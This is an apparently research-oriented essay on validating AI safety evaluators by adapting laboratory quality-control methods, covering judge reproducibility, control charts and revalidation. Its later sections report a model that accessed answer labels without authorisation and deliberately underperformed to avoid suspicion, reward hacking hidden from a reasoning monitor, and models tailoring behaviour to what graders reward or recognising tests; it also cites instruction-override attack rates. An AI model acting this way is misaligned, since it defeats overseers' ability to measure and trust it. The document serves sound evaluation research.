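Style tests are harder to design when the harm is subtle. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges assess advice and automated decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, with ten edited versions of each response. Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety verdicts agreed across versions only 78% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's agreed 99% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was 0.13 because nearly all its verdicts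 were "safe".

Some of the 22% disagreement may be justified. Some edits made a recommendation more confident or more cautious, and confident financial advice based on thin evidence may be less safe than the same advice with a warning. The researchers had no human labels to check this against.

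## Would another laboratory get the same result?

A team can't learn what would happen if somebody else applied its method by repeating its own runs and paraphrasing its own rubric. An outside auditor who adopts a developer's judge will probably use a different provider, write different code around the model and check the verdicts against different annotators. Agreement under these conditions is called reproducibility, and chemists have several ways to test it. The closest equivalent in AI is a series of three joint exercises by government institutes. The institutes found large differences, but the designs of the exercises mostly can't show how much of the difference came from the laboratories.

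### Moving a method to another laboratory

When a drug company moves a validated test from its research site to a factory, the analysts and instruments change. Under the European Medicines Agency's guideline, the factory repeats some or all of the validation, or both sites analyse the same representative samples and compare results. The company can skip this only if it explains why. A developer handing a judge to an auditor could similarly have both sites run it on the same 1,000 saved outputs, half of them harmful. If the judge caught 450 of the 500 harmful outputs at the developer's site and 430 at the auditor's, its true positive rate would have fallen from 90% to 86%. The two teams should agree beforehand how large a drop is acceptable.

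In a co-validation, several sites take part in the original validation and use their combined data to show that the method meets its criteria. This can also count as the transfer, so a developer that knows who will check its work saves effort by involving them early.

In a trial between laboratories, many laboratories apply the same written method to the same samples. Regulatory submissions usually don't need such a trial, but the guideline advises companies to consider one when a method will become a standard, for example in a pharmacopoeia, or when several sites will use it. By that rule, a filter that only one company runs could do without a trial, but Llama Guard or the judge supplied with a public benchmark should have one, because many teams use these evaluators and compare the results.

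Proficiency testing checks the laboratory instead of the method. An organiser regularly sends identical samples to many laboratories, which may use different methods, and scores each one:

z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / standard deviation set by the organiser

If the water contains 10 micrograms of lead per litre and the standard deviation is 0.5, a laboratory that reports 11.2 has a z-score of 2.4. Organisers commonly treat a z-score beyond 2 as a warning and beyond 3 as a failure. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to compare their performance with that of others where such comparisons are available and appropriate.

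### Variation within and between laboratories

The international standard ISO 5725 divides the variation in a trial into two parts:

reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance

Suppose five laboratories run the same judge twice on the same 10,000 outputs and count the flags. The counts are invented.

| Laboratory | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 285 | 291 | 288 |
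| B | 310 | 302 | 306 |
| C | 262 | 270 | 266 |
| D | 296 | 288 | 292 |
| E | 330 | 326 | 328 |

1. The variance of each pair of runs is half the squared difference between them. The average over the five laboratories is 24.4, which is the repeatability variance.
2. The variance of the five laboratory averages is 526. Part of this comes from the runs themselves, so the organiser subtracts 24.4 / 2 = 12.2, which leaves a between-laboratory variance of about 514.
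3. The reproducibility variance is 514 + 24.4 = 538.

The standard deviation is therefore about 5 flags within a laboratory and 23 when the laboratory changes too. Under ISO 5725, two single results should differ by no more than 2.8 times the standard deviation 95% of the time, which is 14 flags within a laboratory and 65 between laboratories. If a developer counted 270 flags and an auditor counted 320, the difference would not suggest that either had made a mistake, but a developer that knew only its own repeatability limit of 14 flags would think the auditor must be wrong.

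### Three institutes and a maths test

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint exercise in October and November 2024 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They tested one model, Llama 3.1 405B, on public benchmarks of maths, reading comprehension and multilingual ability. These benchmarks test capability and involve no safety judge, but the maths part is the closest any of the exercises came to a proper trial.

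All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step through GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Singapore's result was 89.9%, Britain's 94.8% and America's 96.4%. The institutes then shared their code and logs, and traced the differences to how they extracted the final answer and how long they let the model reason. Singapore's corrected result was 96.2%, which lowered the model's measured failure rate from 10.1% to 3.8%.

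The correction reduced the standard deviation between the institutes' results from 3.4 points to 0.9, but some real difference probably remained. The British and American results differ by 1.6 points, which is about twice the standard error of that difference if the published margins of 0.6 and 0.5 points are standard errors, as the size of the benchmark suggests.

In a formal trial, the 89.9% figure would have stayed in the main analysis unless the organiser found that Singapore had departed from the written method. Another team relying on the same loose description could make the same choices and have nobody to compare logs with.

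For the reading test, SQuAD2.0, each institute deliberately wrote its own prompt. Their scores were 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7, and the highest came from the American team, which had spent extra time optimising its prompt. Scores can therefore differ by 9.4 points when laboratories share a benchmark and a general strategy but not the exact procedure.

### Ten languages, mostly one laboratory

The second exercise did test a safety judge. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, describe how institutes from several countries tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, on subjects such as privacy, violent crime and attempts to override the model's instructions. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable, and people labelled the responses too. The judge and the people disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six languages:

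| Language | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

Most often, the judge accepted a response that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content anyway. This resembles the apology effect Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found.

The disagreement rate can make a judge look better than it is. On 800 Japanese responses to prompts from one benchmark, the judge and the annotators disagreed about acceptability only 7.4% of the time. But the judge passed 59 of the 111 responses that the annotators found unacceptable, a false negative rate of 53%. It raised no false alarms, which may be partly because the annotators could see its verdicts. As explained earlier, seeing a judge's verdicts tends to pull annotators' labels towards them.

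The exercise has a basic flaw as a trial between laboratories, because the language and the annotators always changed together. Singapore ran the main tests in all ten languages, and each institute labelled the languages it knew. The 18.9% could mean that the judge understands Japanese poorly, that Japan's annotators were stricter than others, or that the translated prompts led to more borderline responses, and no statistical method can separate these explanations.

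The annotators appear to have affected the results. When a response repeated a password by accident, the Mandarin annotators counted the attack as successful and the English ones did not. Canada's institute labelled the Cantonese responses with Canadian law in mind, under which T. S. Eliot's poems are out of copyright, so a prompt meant to test copyright violation no longer did so. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the responses, so differences between annotators could account for up to a fifth.

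Two reruns could have measured the variation between laboratories directly. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan repeated the Japanese ones, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. However, neither country's chapter compares its rerun with Singapore's results. Vij and colleagues describe repeat runs in English and Japanese as "sufficiently consistent", a description from which nobody can calculate a variance, and they used a single run for the analysis.

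In Japan's chapter, attempts to override instructions succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other 33% and 23%. This fits Singapore's finding that protections against such attacks were weakest outside English. The size of the problem is less certain, because Japan's figures imply that the weaker model handled about 36% of the Japanese attacks acceptably, while the overview gives around 50% for at least one model in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. The overview uses human labels and Japan's figures may be the judge's verdicts, so the difference could come from the laboratory, the labels or both. On another dataset, Japan reported a slightly higher rate of safe responses in Japanese (91.7%) than in English (89.6%), but with 48 prompts the difference is one response.

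### Agents and the same English transcripts

The third exercise covered AI agents. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools. Two judges and human annotators then decided whether the agents had behaved safely. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports average disagreement with the annotators of about 23% for one judge and 28% for the other. Both judges were more lenient than the annotators in most languages.

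These figures may also be too low because the annotators could still consult the judges' verdicts, which the organisers had moved off the main annotation sheet after complaints about the previous exercise.

The institutes don't seem to have calculated disagreement in the same way. The overview gives 41% as the second judge's highest disagreement rate in any language. Australia's chapter gives that judge's rates in Mandarin as 45% on fraud tasks and 65% on leak tasks, so the overall Mandarin rate should be at least 45%. The overview left out tasks that people had marked as impossible to assess, and Australia may have counted them. A written method has to specify how to calculate disagreement as well as how to label results.

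The English tasks come closer to a real comparison, because several institutes checked the labels on transcripts that Singapore produced. Japan and Australia both published pass rates for these tasks, and their figures differ by at most one task in nearly every group. The exception is a group of 25 harmless but ambiguous requests, such as one to send information to a person whose name matches several contacts. Japan passed 7 of one agent's attempts and Australia passed 3. (Japan warns that its model letters may not match those in the main report, but the other figures suggest that they do.) Seah and colleagues mention that some annotators forced a pass or fail on doubtful cases while others marked them as impossible to assess, which could account for the difference. One judge passed 18 of the same 25 attempts, which is far too lenient by either country's standard.

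Japan's figures also show why a trial must compare individual verdicts. These are the results for the other agent on the English tasks, with the published percentages converted to counts:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Passed by annotators | Passed by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious request | 93 | 46 | 61 |
| Harmless request, but a tool returns a malicious instruction | 38 | 25 | 10 |
| Harmless but ambiguous request | 25 | 17 | 17 |
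| Total | 156 | 88 | 88 |

The judge's overall pass rate matched the annotators' exactly, although the judge and annotators disagreed on at least 30 tasks (19%). In a proficiency test that scored only the pass rate, this judge would have received a z-score of 0, the best possible.

Another part of the exercise tested how well agents could solve hacking puzzles. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office started from a shared baseline, with ten attempts at each puzzle, and then each varied different settings. They analysed the results with the statistical framework described in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). The model they chose had terms for the benchmark, the agent, the tools, the prompt, the temperature and the number of tokens, but none for the laboratory.

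The computing environment affected some results. Both agents failed one puzzle on all ten attempts, and in the logs the virtual machine couldn't find the address of a file that opened normally in a web browser. Signs of such faults appeared in 13% of one agent's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. An institute with different network settings might have rated the agents as more capable.

### Designing a proper trial

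A trial of a safety judge should give every laboratory the same saved outputs. If each laboratory generates its own, differences in the tested model's answers get mixed up with differences in judging. The organiser might choose 1,000 outputs, half of them harmful, and label them with codes that conceal which model wrote them and how any evaluator judged them. Every laboratory then receives the same written method, which specifies the exact rubric, model version, settings, length limit, rule for unreadable verdicts and formula for each reported rate.

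Laboratories should write their own code from the written method at least once, even if they later adopt a common program. Sharing one program from the start would remove much of the variation between them, since code, unlike a chemist's technique, can be copied exactly. But it would also hide shared mistakes. If all three institutes had used Singapore's original code for the maths test, they would probably have agreed on a figure close to 89.9%.

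Three laboratories are too few to measure how much results vary between laboratories. If the results follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate (a 95% confidence interval). With eight laboratories, the interval is about two thirds to twice the estimate.

To find out where the differences come from, the laboratories need to run the judge under several conditions. The organiser could provide a common host (the service that runs the model) and ask each laboratory to write a second rubric from the same definition of harm. The results might look like this, again with invented numbers:

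| What the laboratories share | Standard deviation between results | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric and host | 8 flags | 64 |
| Rubric only | 12 flags | 144 |
| Host only | 40 flags | 1,600 |

Using different hosts adds 144 − 64 = 80 to the variance, and using different rubrics adds 1,600 − 64 = 1,536. Agreeing on a provider would therefore hardly help, and the laboratories should work on the definition of harm. The subtraction assumes the host and the rubric affect the variance separately. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already recommends using the same rubrics and graders when comparing models, but a trial would show how much doing so matters.

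The protocol should also require a separate comparison of annotators across laboratories. At least two laboratories should label the same outputs in each language, without seeing the judge's verdicts or each other's labels. For example, laboratories in France and Canada could label the French outputs, and laboratories in Singapore and Australia could label the Mandarin ones.

The ISO 5725 calculation works on totals. Generalised linear mixed models are better for individual yes-or-no verdicts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) recommends them for benchmarks and applies them to the scores of 22 language models on three benchmarks. It divides the variation in those scores into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question.

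NIST's announcement, *New Report*, says the tested models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. On the table problems, their results were more consistent when the same question was repeated but varied more from question to question. A judge can show either pattern too, and repeated runs help only with inconsistency on the same output.

For a trial, the model would need extra terms:

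log-odds of a flag = average + output + laboratory + host + rubric

The analyst uses all the verdicts together to estimate a separate variance for each term after the average. The output term accounts for some outputs being much more blatantly harmful than others. A similar model for human labels can include a term for the annotator. *AI Cartography* (2026) divides benchmark scores in a comparable way, with separate terms for a model's architecture, the benchmark, the contributor and the deployment.

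Keller and colleagues also distinguish accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on all similar questions. The second is harder to estimate, and two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. The same distinction applies to laboratories. An analyst interested only in the eight participating laboratories can report how much their results differed. To predict what a ninth would find, the analyst has to treat the eight as a sample of all the laboratories that might use the method, which widens the margin of error. The participants must also resemble the eventual users, so eight government institutes that meet every week would be a poor choice for validating a judge that anyone can download.

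## How long does a validation stay valid?

A validation describes how a method performed when it was tested. Chemists keep checking a method for as long as they use it, because instruments age and suppliers change their reagents. Safety evaluators need similar checks, but they also face a problem that chemists measuring lead in water do not, because a model can adapt to the evaluator.

### Checks in routine use

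The smallest check is a system suitability test, which the laboratory runs with each batch of samples. The laboratory tests predefined materials, such as positive and negative controls, and the batch's results count only if these materials perform as expected. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q14 Guideline on analytical procedure development* (2023) makes this test part of the method.

For an evaluator, the materials might be 20 blatantly harmful outputs and 20 plainly safe ones that it classified correctly in every run of the validation. If it later gets one wrong, something in the set-up has probably changed. For example, the provider may have changed the format of the evaluator's replies, so that the team's code reads every verdict as "safe". But forty easy items won't reveal a gradual loss of accuracy.

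For that, laboratories use control charts. The analyst measures the same stable material in every run and plots the results over time. Magnusson, Hovind and colleagues (2026), in *Handbook of Internal Quality Control*, put warning limits two standard deviations either side of the average and action limits three. They recommend withholding results in two cases:

- the control result is outside the action limits
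- the control result is between a warning limit and an action limit, and so was at least one of the previous two, on the same side.

If a method is working properly and its results follow a normal distribution, these rules stop it by mistake about 0.54% of the time. After a stop, the analyst measures the control material twice more, looks for a fault if the results are still bad, and reanalyses every sample measured since the last good control result.

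### A weekly chart for an evaluator

Suppose a team reruns its evaluator every week on a fixed set of 500 harmful and 500 safe outputs. Over the first 25 weeks, the evaluator catches 450 of the harmful outputs on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The limits are:

- warning: 450 ± 2 × 3, or 444 and 456
- action: 450 ± 3 × 3, or 441 and 459

The next six weeks might look like this (the counts are invented):

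| Week | Under 441 (stop) | 441–443 (warning) | 444–456 (normal) | 457–459 (warning) | Over 459 (stop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | | | 452 | | |
| 27 | | | 447 | | |
| 28 | | | 445 | | |
| 29 | | 443 | | | |
| 30 | | | 446 | | |
| 31 | | 442 | | | |

The team stops in week 31, because two of the last three results are in the lower warning zone. By then the true positive rate has fallen from 90% to 88.4%. The team should keep a second chart for the safe outputs, since an evaluator can also start raising more false alarms.

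The standard chart for proportions would have missed this decline. SAS's *PCHART Statement* explains that the chart's limits are a multiple of the proportion's standard error. For a rate of 90% on 500 items, the standard error is 6.7 items, so action limits at three standard errors would be 430 and 470. These limits are too wide here because the formula assumes a new sample of items each time. The items in this check stay the same, so only the evaluator's inconsistency matters.

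Magnusson and colleagues accept about 25 results for preliminary limits, but want at least 60, collected over a year, before a laboratory sets final limits. A team could run an evaluator 60 times in an afternoon, but the standard deviation would probably be too small because the results would not include day-to-day variation.

The limits can also be stricter than the purpose requires. If the protocol tolerates any true positive rate within 3 points of 90%, the team could set the action limits at 435 and 465 and the warning limits at 440 and 460, and the evaluator would still be running in week 31. Wider limits are especially useful for a team that keeps separate charts for 20 kinds of harm. With the usual limits and independent errors, at least one chart would trigger a false stop in about 10% of weeks, or five times a year.

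How often to run the control set depends on how much work a bad result would undo. If a filter screens a million exchanges a day, a week of faulty screening could leave seven million verdicts in doubt, so its operators should run the set daily.

Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, also argues for continuous checks, and calls it a "compliance fiction" to assume that a system still complies because it once passed an assessment. The proposed software uses a panel of judges to score a model's live answers and quarantines models whose behaviour drifts. But a falling score could mean that the model got worse or the judge got stricter, and only a control set with known labels can show which. The four small judges in the paper agreed with human labels 51.5% to 69.1% of the time, which is too low to justify quarantining a model without human review.

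### What changes for an evaluator

A team that reaches its judge through a provider's service may not know when the provider has replaced the model behind the name. Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens, but differences between versions show how much it could matter, and a newer judge is not always better. In the tables published by Norman and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the labels less well than the older GPT-4.1-mini on two of three benchmarks, with a kappa of 0.376 against 0.432 on MT-Bench and 0.372 against 0.466 on JudgeBench. Between versions 4 and 4.6, Claude Sonnet's kappa rose from 0.633 to 0.782 on JudgeBench but fell slightly, from 0.886 to 0.871, on RewardBench. Requesting a dated version of the model helps until the provider withdraws it.

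Content policies change too. While Dussert was writing, the EU was postponing its duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027 and consulting on which systems count as high-risk. A revised policy can make a validation obsolete even if the evaluator stays the same. Suppose the new policy reclassifies 50 of the 500 safe outputs in the control set as harmful, and the evaluator flags 5 of those. Its true positive rate falls from 450 out of 500 (90%) to 455 out of 550 (83%). The control chart won't show this until somebody relabels the set.

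A newly tested model may write answers unlike any in the validation. As described earlier, Fiedler found that one judge had very different error rates on two models' answers, and Norman and colleagues found that some of the judges they tested ranked very differently on different benchmarks.

Chemists who rely on statistical models use software to test whether each new sample's readings resemble the data used to build the model, and EMA treats repeated failures as a reason to reassess the model. A team could similarly compare the length, language and format of a new model's answers with those in the validation set, and label a fresh sample of answers if they differ.

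Finally, the validation set can leak into training data, as discussed earlier, or its answers can leak during a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct labels, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". If a developer later trains on records of such a test, the labels become training data.

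If labelled items leaked into the judge's training data, the control chart would show what looks like an improvement, so a result above the upper limit also needs an explanation. To test for a leak, the team could split its labelled items at random at the start and lock one half away. If each half contains 500 harmful items, and a judge later catches 96% of them in the half used often but 88% in the locked half, the difference is far too large to be chance.

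When a method changes, EMA's guideline asks for a full validation if the new version works on a different principle, and for a repeat of the affected parts if the principle stays the same. It covers machine learning only in passing, but says that similar principles could apply. For evaluators, they might lead to these rules:

| Change | What the team repeats |
|---|---|
| An activation probe replaces a judge | Full validation, and a comparison of both on the same outputs |
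| New version of the judge model | Error rates, specificity, detection limit, repeatability and robustness |
| Reworded rubric, same policy | Error rates and style tests |
| Revised policy | Labelling of the reference set, then error rates |
| New tested model | Error rates and detection limit, on that model's outputs |
| New host for the same judge | Comparison of verdicts on the same outputs |
| Suspected leak | Error rates on a new private set |

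An updated evaluator should meet the same acceptance criteria as the original, unless its purpose has changed. This prevents a team from responding to a failed revalidation by lowering the standard.

### A chemical doesn't adapt to the test

These checks assume that testing doesn't change the material being tested. That is true of lead in a laboratory sample, but when a model is trained on an evaluator's verdicts, its unsafe outputs can become harder for that evaluator to detect. This is the most serious objection to borrowing from chemistry. A validation measures performance on outputs that nobody has optimised against the evaluator, and training replaces them with outputs that have been.

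Suppose a model gives 200 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts, and the evaluator catches 180. The developer then trains the model to avoid flags. Harmful answers of the kind the evaluator catches fall from 180 to 18, while the kind it misses, which the training doesn't penalize, increase from 20 to 40. Leaving false alarms aside, flags have fallen by 90%, but harmful answers by only 71%, from 200 to 58. The evaluator's true positive rate has dropped from 90% to 31% (18 of 58). The evaluator itself hasn't changed, so a control chart based on the old outputs would still show 90%.

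The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, silent hacks roughly quadrupled and openly discussed ones fell by only about 10%. A monitor that counted hacking terms would have recorded a large improvement. The penalty was probably the cause, because in a comparable run without visibility of the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start.

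This kind of adaptation can happen without the model knowing anything about its evaluator, because training favours whatever escapes the penalty. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied models that do take the evaluator into account. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run without safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents about what its grader (the system that scores its work) rewards. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other set reversed this. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to choose between keeping a promise and finishing the work.

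| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. An evaluator that rewarded honesty would have rated the late version as more honest than the early one, at 9% against 24%, although the late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding evaluations, the late version also followed the grader's preferences more than the early one did, though the strength of the trend varied. Released models may behave differently because they go through safety training.

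### Why measurement needs a separate evaluator

A developer therefore shouldn't measure a model with the evaluator that trained it. Chemists follow a similar rule. Magnusson and colleagues consider it extremely important to prepare synthetic control samples from different chemicals than those used in the calibration solutions. If both come from the same impure bottle, the control result will look correct despite the error.

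In the example above, a separate evaluator with a true positive rate of 90% on the remaining harmful answers would flag about 52 of the 58, compared with 18 for the first evaluator. But a second evaluator with the same weaknesses would miss many of the 40 answers the first one missed, so the team has to validate it on newly labelled outputs of the trained model.

Developers must also keep the second evaluator's verdicts out of training entirely. A developer that trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on the second evaluator has begun to optimise against that evaluator too. The same applies to the model's written reasoning. In Google's comparison run, the model kept mentioning its hacks in its reasoning, so a monitor could still have found them there.

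### Opponents in sport and food

Some laboratories face opponents who adapt. Athletes choose drugs and doses that tests are likely to miss, and the producers who put melamine in milk exploited a known weakness of the protein test. These laboratories have three main defences, and each has an equivalent in AI evaluation.

Secrecy makes it harder to prepare for a test. Doping officers arrive unannounced, and food inspectors buy products from ordinary shops. A developer can similarly keep its test prompts private and make them look like everyday traffic.

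Several methods are harder to fool than one. Besides testing for particular drugs, anti-doping bodies track an athlete's blood values over years, because doping can disturb these even after the drug has left the body. An AI team can combine a judge with an activation probe, or run the code in an answer.

Anti-doping rules also allow laboratories to retest stored samples for up to ten years, and newer methods found more than 100 positive samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics. AI developers can retest a saved model indefinitely, whereas a urine sample runs out. Later tests can reveal abilities that were unknown at release. According to Cheng, nobody knew when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out that it was unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning, because the benchmark for this didn't exist yet.

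These defences work less well against a model that recognises tests, because it can give a harmless answer and leave even a perfect evaluator with nothing to find. Højmark and colleagues publish transcripts in which this seems to happen. GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's and the users' preferences as a test, and wrote its code the way the users wanted. Another model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. These transcripts are hand-picked examples, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

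Højmark and colleagues trained the false beliefs into the model instead of stating them in the prompt, so that the model would be less likely to recognise the test. Outside testers can do this only if they can train the model. A probe might still detect that a model has recognised a test, but a developer that trained against the probe would weaken it, as with any other evaluator.

A model also gets far more practice than an athlete, who may take a few dozen tests in a year, because a training run can use millions of verdicts. Even a secret test set becomes less reliable if the developer checks every new version against it, since each score reveals a little about what scores well.

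Retesting comes too late to prevent harm, but the threat of it may discourage cheating in sport, because athletes deciding whether to dope know they could lose a medal years later. The same threat may make a developer more careful, but it would influence a model only if training had taught the model to take later tests into account.

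## What should the protocol require of each kind of evaluator?

The protocol below combines laboratory rules with the evidence on safety evaluators. It isn't an existing standard, and no standards body has adopted it.

Its closest laboratory model is a screening test. European laboratories use fast tests to screen meat, milk and honey for residues of veterinary medicines, then run slower confirmatory tests on the positives. The European Union Reference Laboratories' *EURL Guidance Document on Screening Method Validation* (2023) requires laboratories to check every screening method's specificity, detection capability, stability and ruggedness. They must compare the average result with the true value only if the method reports an amount. The method may miss at most 5% of samples contaminated at a chosen target concentration. The target is half the legal limit where possible, which makes a miss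 at the legal limit even less likely.

A filter can have a similar margin. If an answer becomes dangerous when it contains all eight steps of an account-hacking method, the team could require the filter to catch answers with only six.

### The protocol in order

1. State the purpose and the measurand. The team names the decision that the verdicts will support and the exact property that the evaluator should detect. It also decides whether to automate the judgement at all.
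2. Set the scope, meaning the models, languages, kinds of harm and lengths of text for which the team will claim that the evaluator works.
3. Build the reference standard. At least two qualified people label each item without seeing the evaluator's verdict, and a panel settles disagreements.
4. Choose the tests that the purpose requires.
5. Fix the acceptance criteria and sample sizes, and lock the document before anyone runs the evaluator on the validation items.
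6. Run the tests and report every result, including failures.
7. Release the evaluator only for the part of the scope in which it met the criteria. A competent person who didn't build it signs the release.
8. List the changes that will trigger revalidation, and start routine checks.

The decision in step 1 about automating comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which warns that automation can lead testers to measure whatever a machine can score easily.

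The work of validating an evaluator depends largely on the scope claimed for it. The Community Reference Laboratories' *Guidelines for the Validation of Screening Methods for Residues of Veterinary Medicines* (2010) require validation to cover every combination of drug, species and tissue that a laboratory claims. The EU has since replaced the decision behind these guidelines, according to its legal database EUR-Lex, but the principle suits evaluators well. A filter for four kinds of harm in five languages would have 20 combinations to validate. Laboratories save work by testing one or two drugs from each family, ideally those that the method detects least well. A team could similarly run a pilot to find the type of fraud that the filter misses most often, then validate it on that type. Taking the same shortcut with languages is riskier, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that judges'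 verdicts were inconsistent across six languages.

The team also has to test the whole evaluator, not its parts. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) compares human labels with the final output of a chain of judges, because that output can be wrong even when most of the separate decisions are correct. If a label depends on three independent decisions that are each right 95% of the time, all three will be right only about 86% of the time.

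Panels designed to reduce false alarms can also miss more harmful items. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes how MagicSchool, an educational AI company, reduced false alarms in its 21 evaluators. Some used panels that stop as soon as one judge passes an item, so the panel flags an item only if every judge does. If three judges each miss 10% of harmful items independently, such a panel misses about 27%.

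A company with many similar evaluators can avoid some repetition. The European Medicines Agency's guideline allows a shorter validation when a laboratory uses an established procedure for a new purpose and can justify the omissions. Similarly, a team that adds a rubric to the same model and code could reuse its evidence on unreadable outputs. It would still need to measure the new rubric's error rates, since MagicSchool found that its evaluators needed different solutions.

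### What the report has to contain

A report should give the evaluator's counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations with images, gives only overall agreement. Its judge matched people's safety verdicts on 269 of 300 conversations (89.7%). If 60 of the 300 were unsafe, the judge could have caught anywhere from 29 to all 60 of them, depending on how many of the 31 disagreements were misses rather than false alarms.

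*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) publishes the counts behind its false negative rate, which lets readers correct a mistake in it. Its evaluator decides whether a judge's written reasons support the judge's verdict. People found 52 sets of reasons supportive, and the evaluator rejected 10 of these, so its false negative rate in the sample was 19%. The paper gives 12.8%, which is 10 divided by the 78 sets that the evaluator rejected. Neither figure applies to ordinary use, because the researchers included extra rejected items in the sample.

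### Which criteria apply to which use

The table assumes that the filter gives yes-or-no verdicts. "Conditional" means that the team needs the test only in the case described.

| Criterion | Benchmark scoring | Live filter | Agent monitor | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined measurand | Required: readers compare the rates | Required: annotators need a policy to apply | Required: reviewers must know what to confirm | Required: the model learns whatever earns reward |
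| True positive rate | Required: misses lower the reported rate | Required: each miss reaches a user | Required: nobody reads the sessions it passes | Required: training favours the harm it misses |
| False positive rate | Required: false alarms raise the reported rate | Required: each one blocks a user | Required: false alarms use up reviewers' time | Required: false alarms teach the model to refuse harmless requests |
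| Specificity | Required: models write in different styles | Required: attackers can add misleading text | Required: an agent's own explanation may mislead it | Required: the model can learn to look safe |
| Detection limit within one item | Conditional: if answers are long or partly harmful | Required: a few working steps may be enough | Required: a long session may contain one bad action | Conditional: if answers are long or partly harmful |
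| Detection limit for a failure rate | Required: the result is a rate | Not applicable: it acts on single answers | Conditional: if the team reports how often agents misbehave | Not applicable: each answer gets its own reward |
| Calibrated response | Conditional: if it gives graded scores | Not applicable: it only blocks or passes | Conditional: if reviewers treat scores as probabilities | Conditional: if the reward is a graded score |
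| Repeatability | Required: random changes can look like differences between models | Required: an attacker can simply try again | Required: most sessions get only one verdict | Conditional: if training uses few verdicts, since random errors otherwise average out |
| Intermediate precision | Required: teams compare models tested months apart | Required: it runs every day | Required: it runs every day | Conditional: if training lasts for weeks |
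| Robustness | Required: other teams will change small details | Required: hosts and settings change during use | Required: the code that prepares transcripts changes | Conditional: if the set-up changes during training |
| Reproducibility | Conditional: if other teams use the judge | Conditional: if several companies run it | Conditional: if outside auditors run it | Not applicable: only the developer uses it |
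| Tests on outputs that have adapted to it | Conditional: if an attack or training used its verdicts | Required: attackers learn from what it blocks | Conditional: if its flags influence training | Required: training changes the outputs |

Specificity, repeatability, intermediate precision, robustness and reproducibility carry over directly from the laboratory. The experiments that test them compare verdicts under different conditions, which works the same way for a judge as for an instrument. Fixing criteria in advance and revalidating after changes also carry over.

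Accuracy, detection limit and range need new definitions. Accuracy becomes two error rates. There are two detection limits, because harm can be faint within one answer or rare across many. The range of a filter is the variety of texts on which it works, such as English answers of up to 2,000 words, rather than an interval of concentrations as in chemistry. For a failure rate, the range is still an interval of values, and its lower end is the quantitation limit.

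Linearity mostly doesn't apply to evaluators that give yes-or-no verdicts, because those verdicts have no scale. The European Union Reference Laboratories say that a laboratory that validates a numerical method only as a yes-or-no test must disregard the numbers in routine use. By the same rule, a team that validates ShieldGemma only at its 0.5 threshold shouldn't claim that an answer scoring 0.9 is worse than one scoring 0.6.

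### How many items the tests need

Suppose an evaluator misses a share m of harmful items. The chance that it catches all n harmful items in a test is (1 − m)^n. When this chance is 5% or less, a perfect score is good evidence that the true miss rate is below m. Solving for n gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m)

For a 5% limit on the miss rate, this is −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, which rounds up to 59 items. A 1% limit needs 299 items. The same formula works for false positives, so a 0.1% limit on their rate needs 2,995 safe items. Dividing 3 by the limit gives nearly the same answers.

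Every error raises the number. The table shows how many items a team needs at 95% confidence, using exact binomial calculations.

| Errors in the test | Limit of 5% | Limit of 1% | Limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
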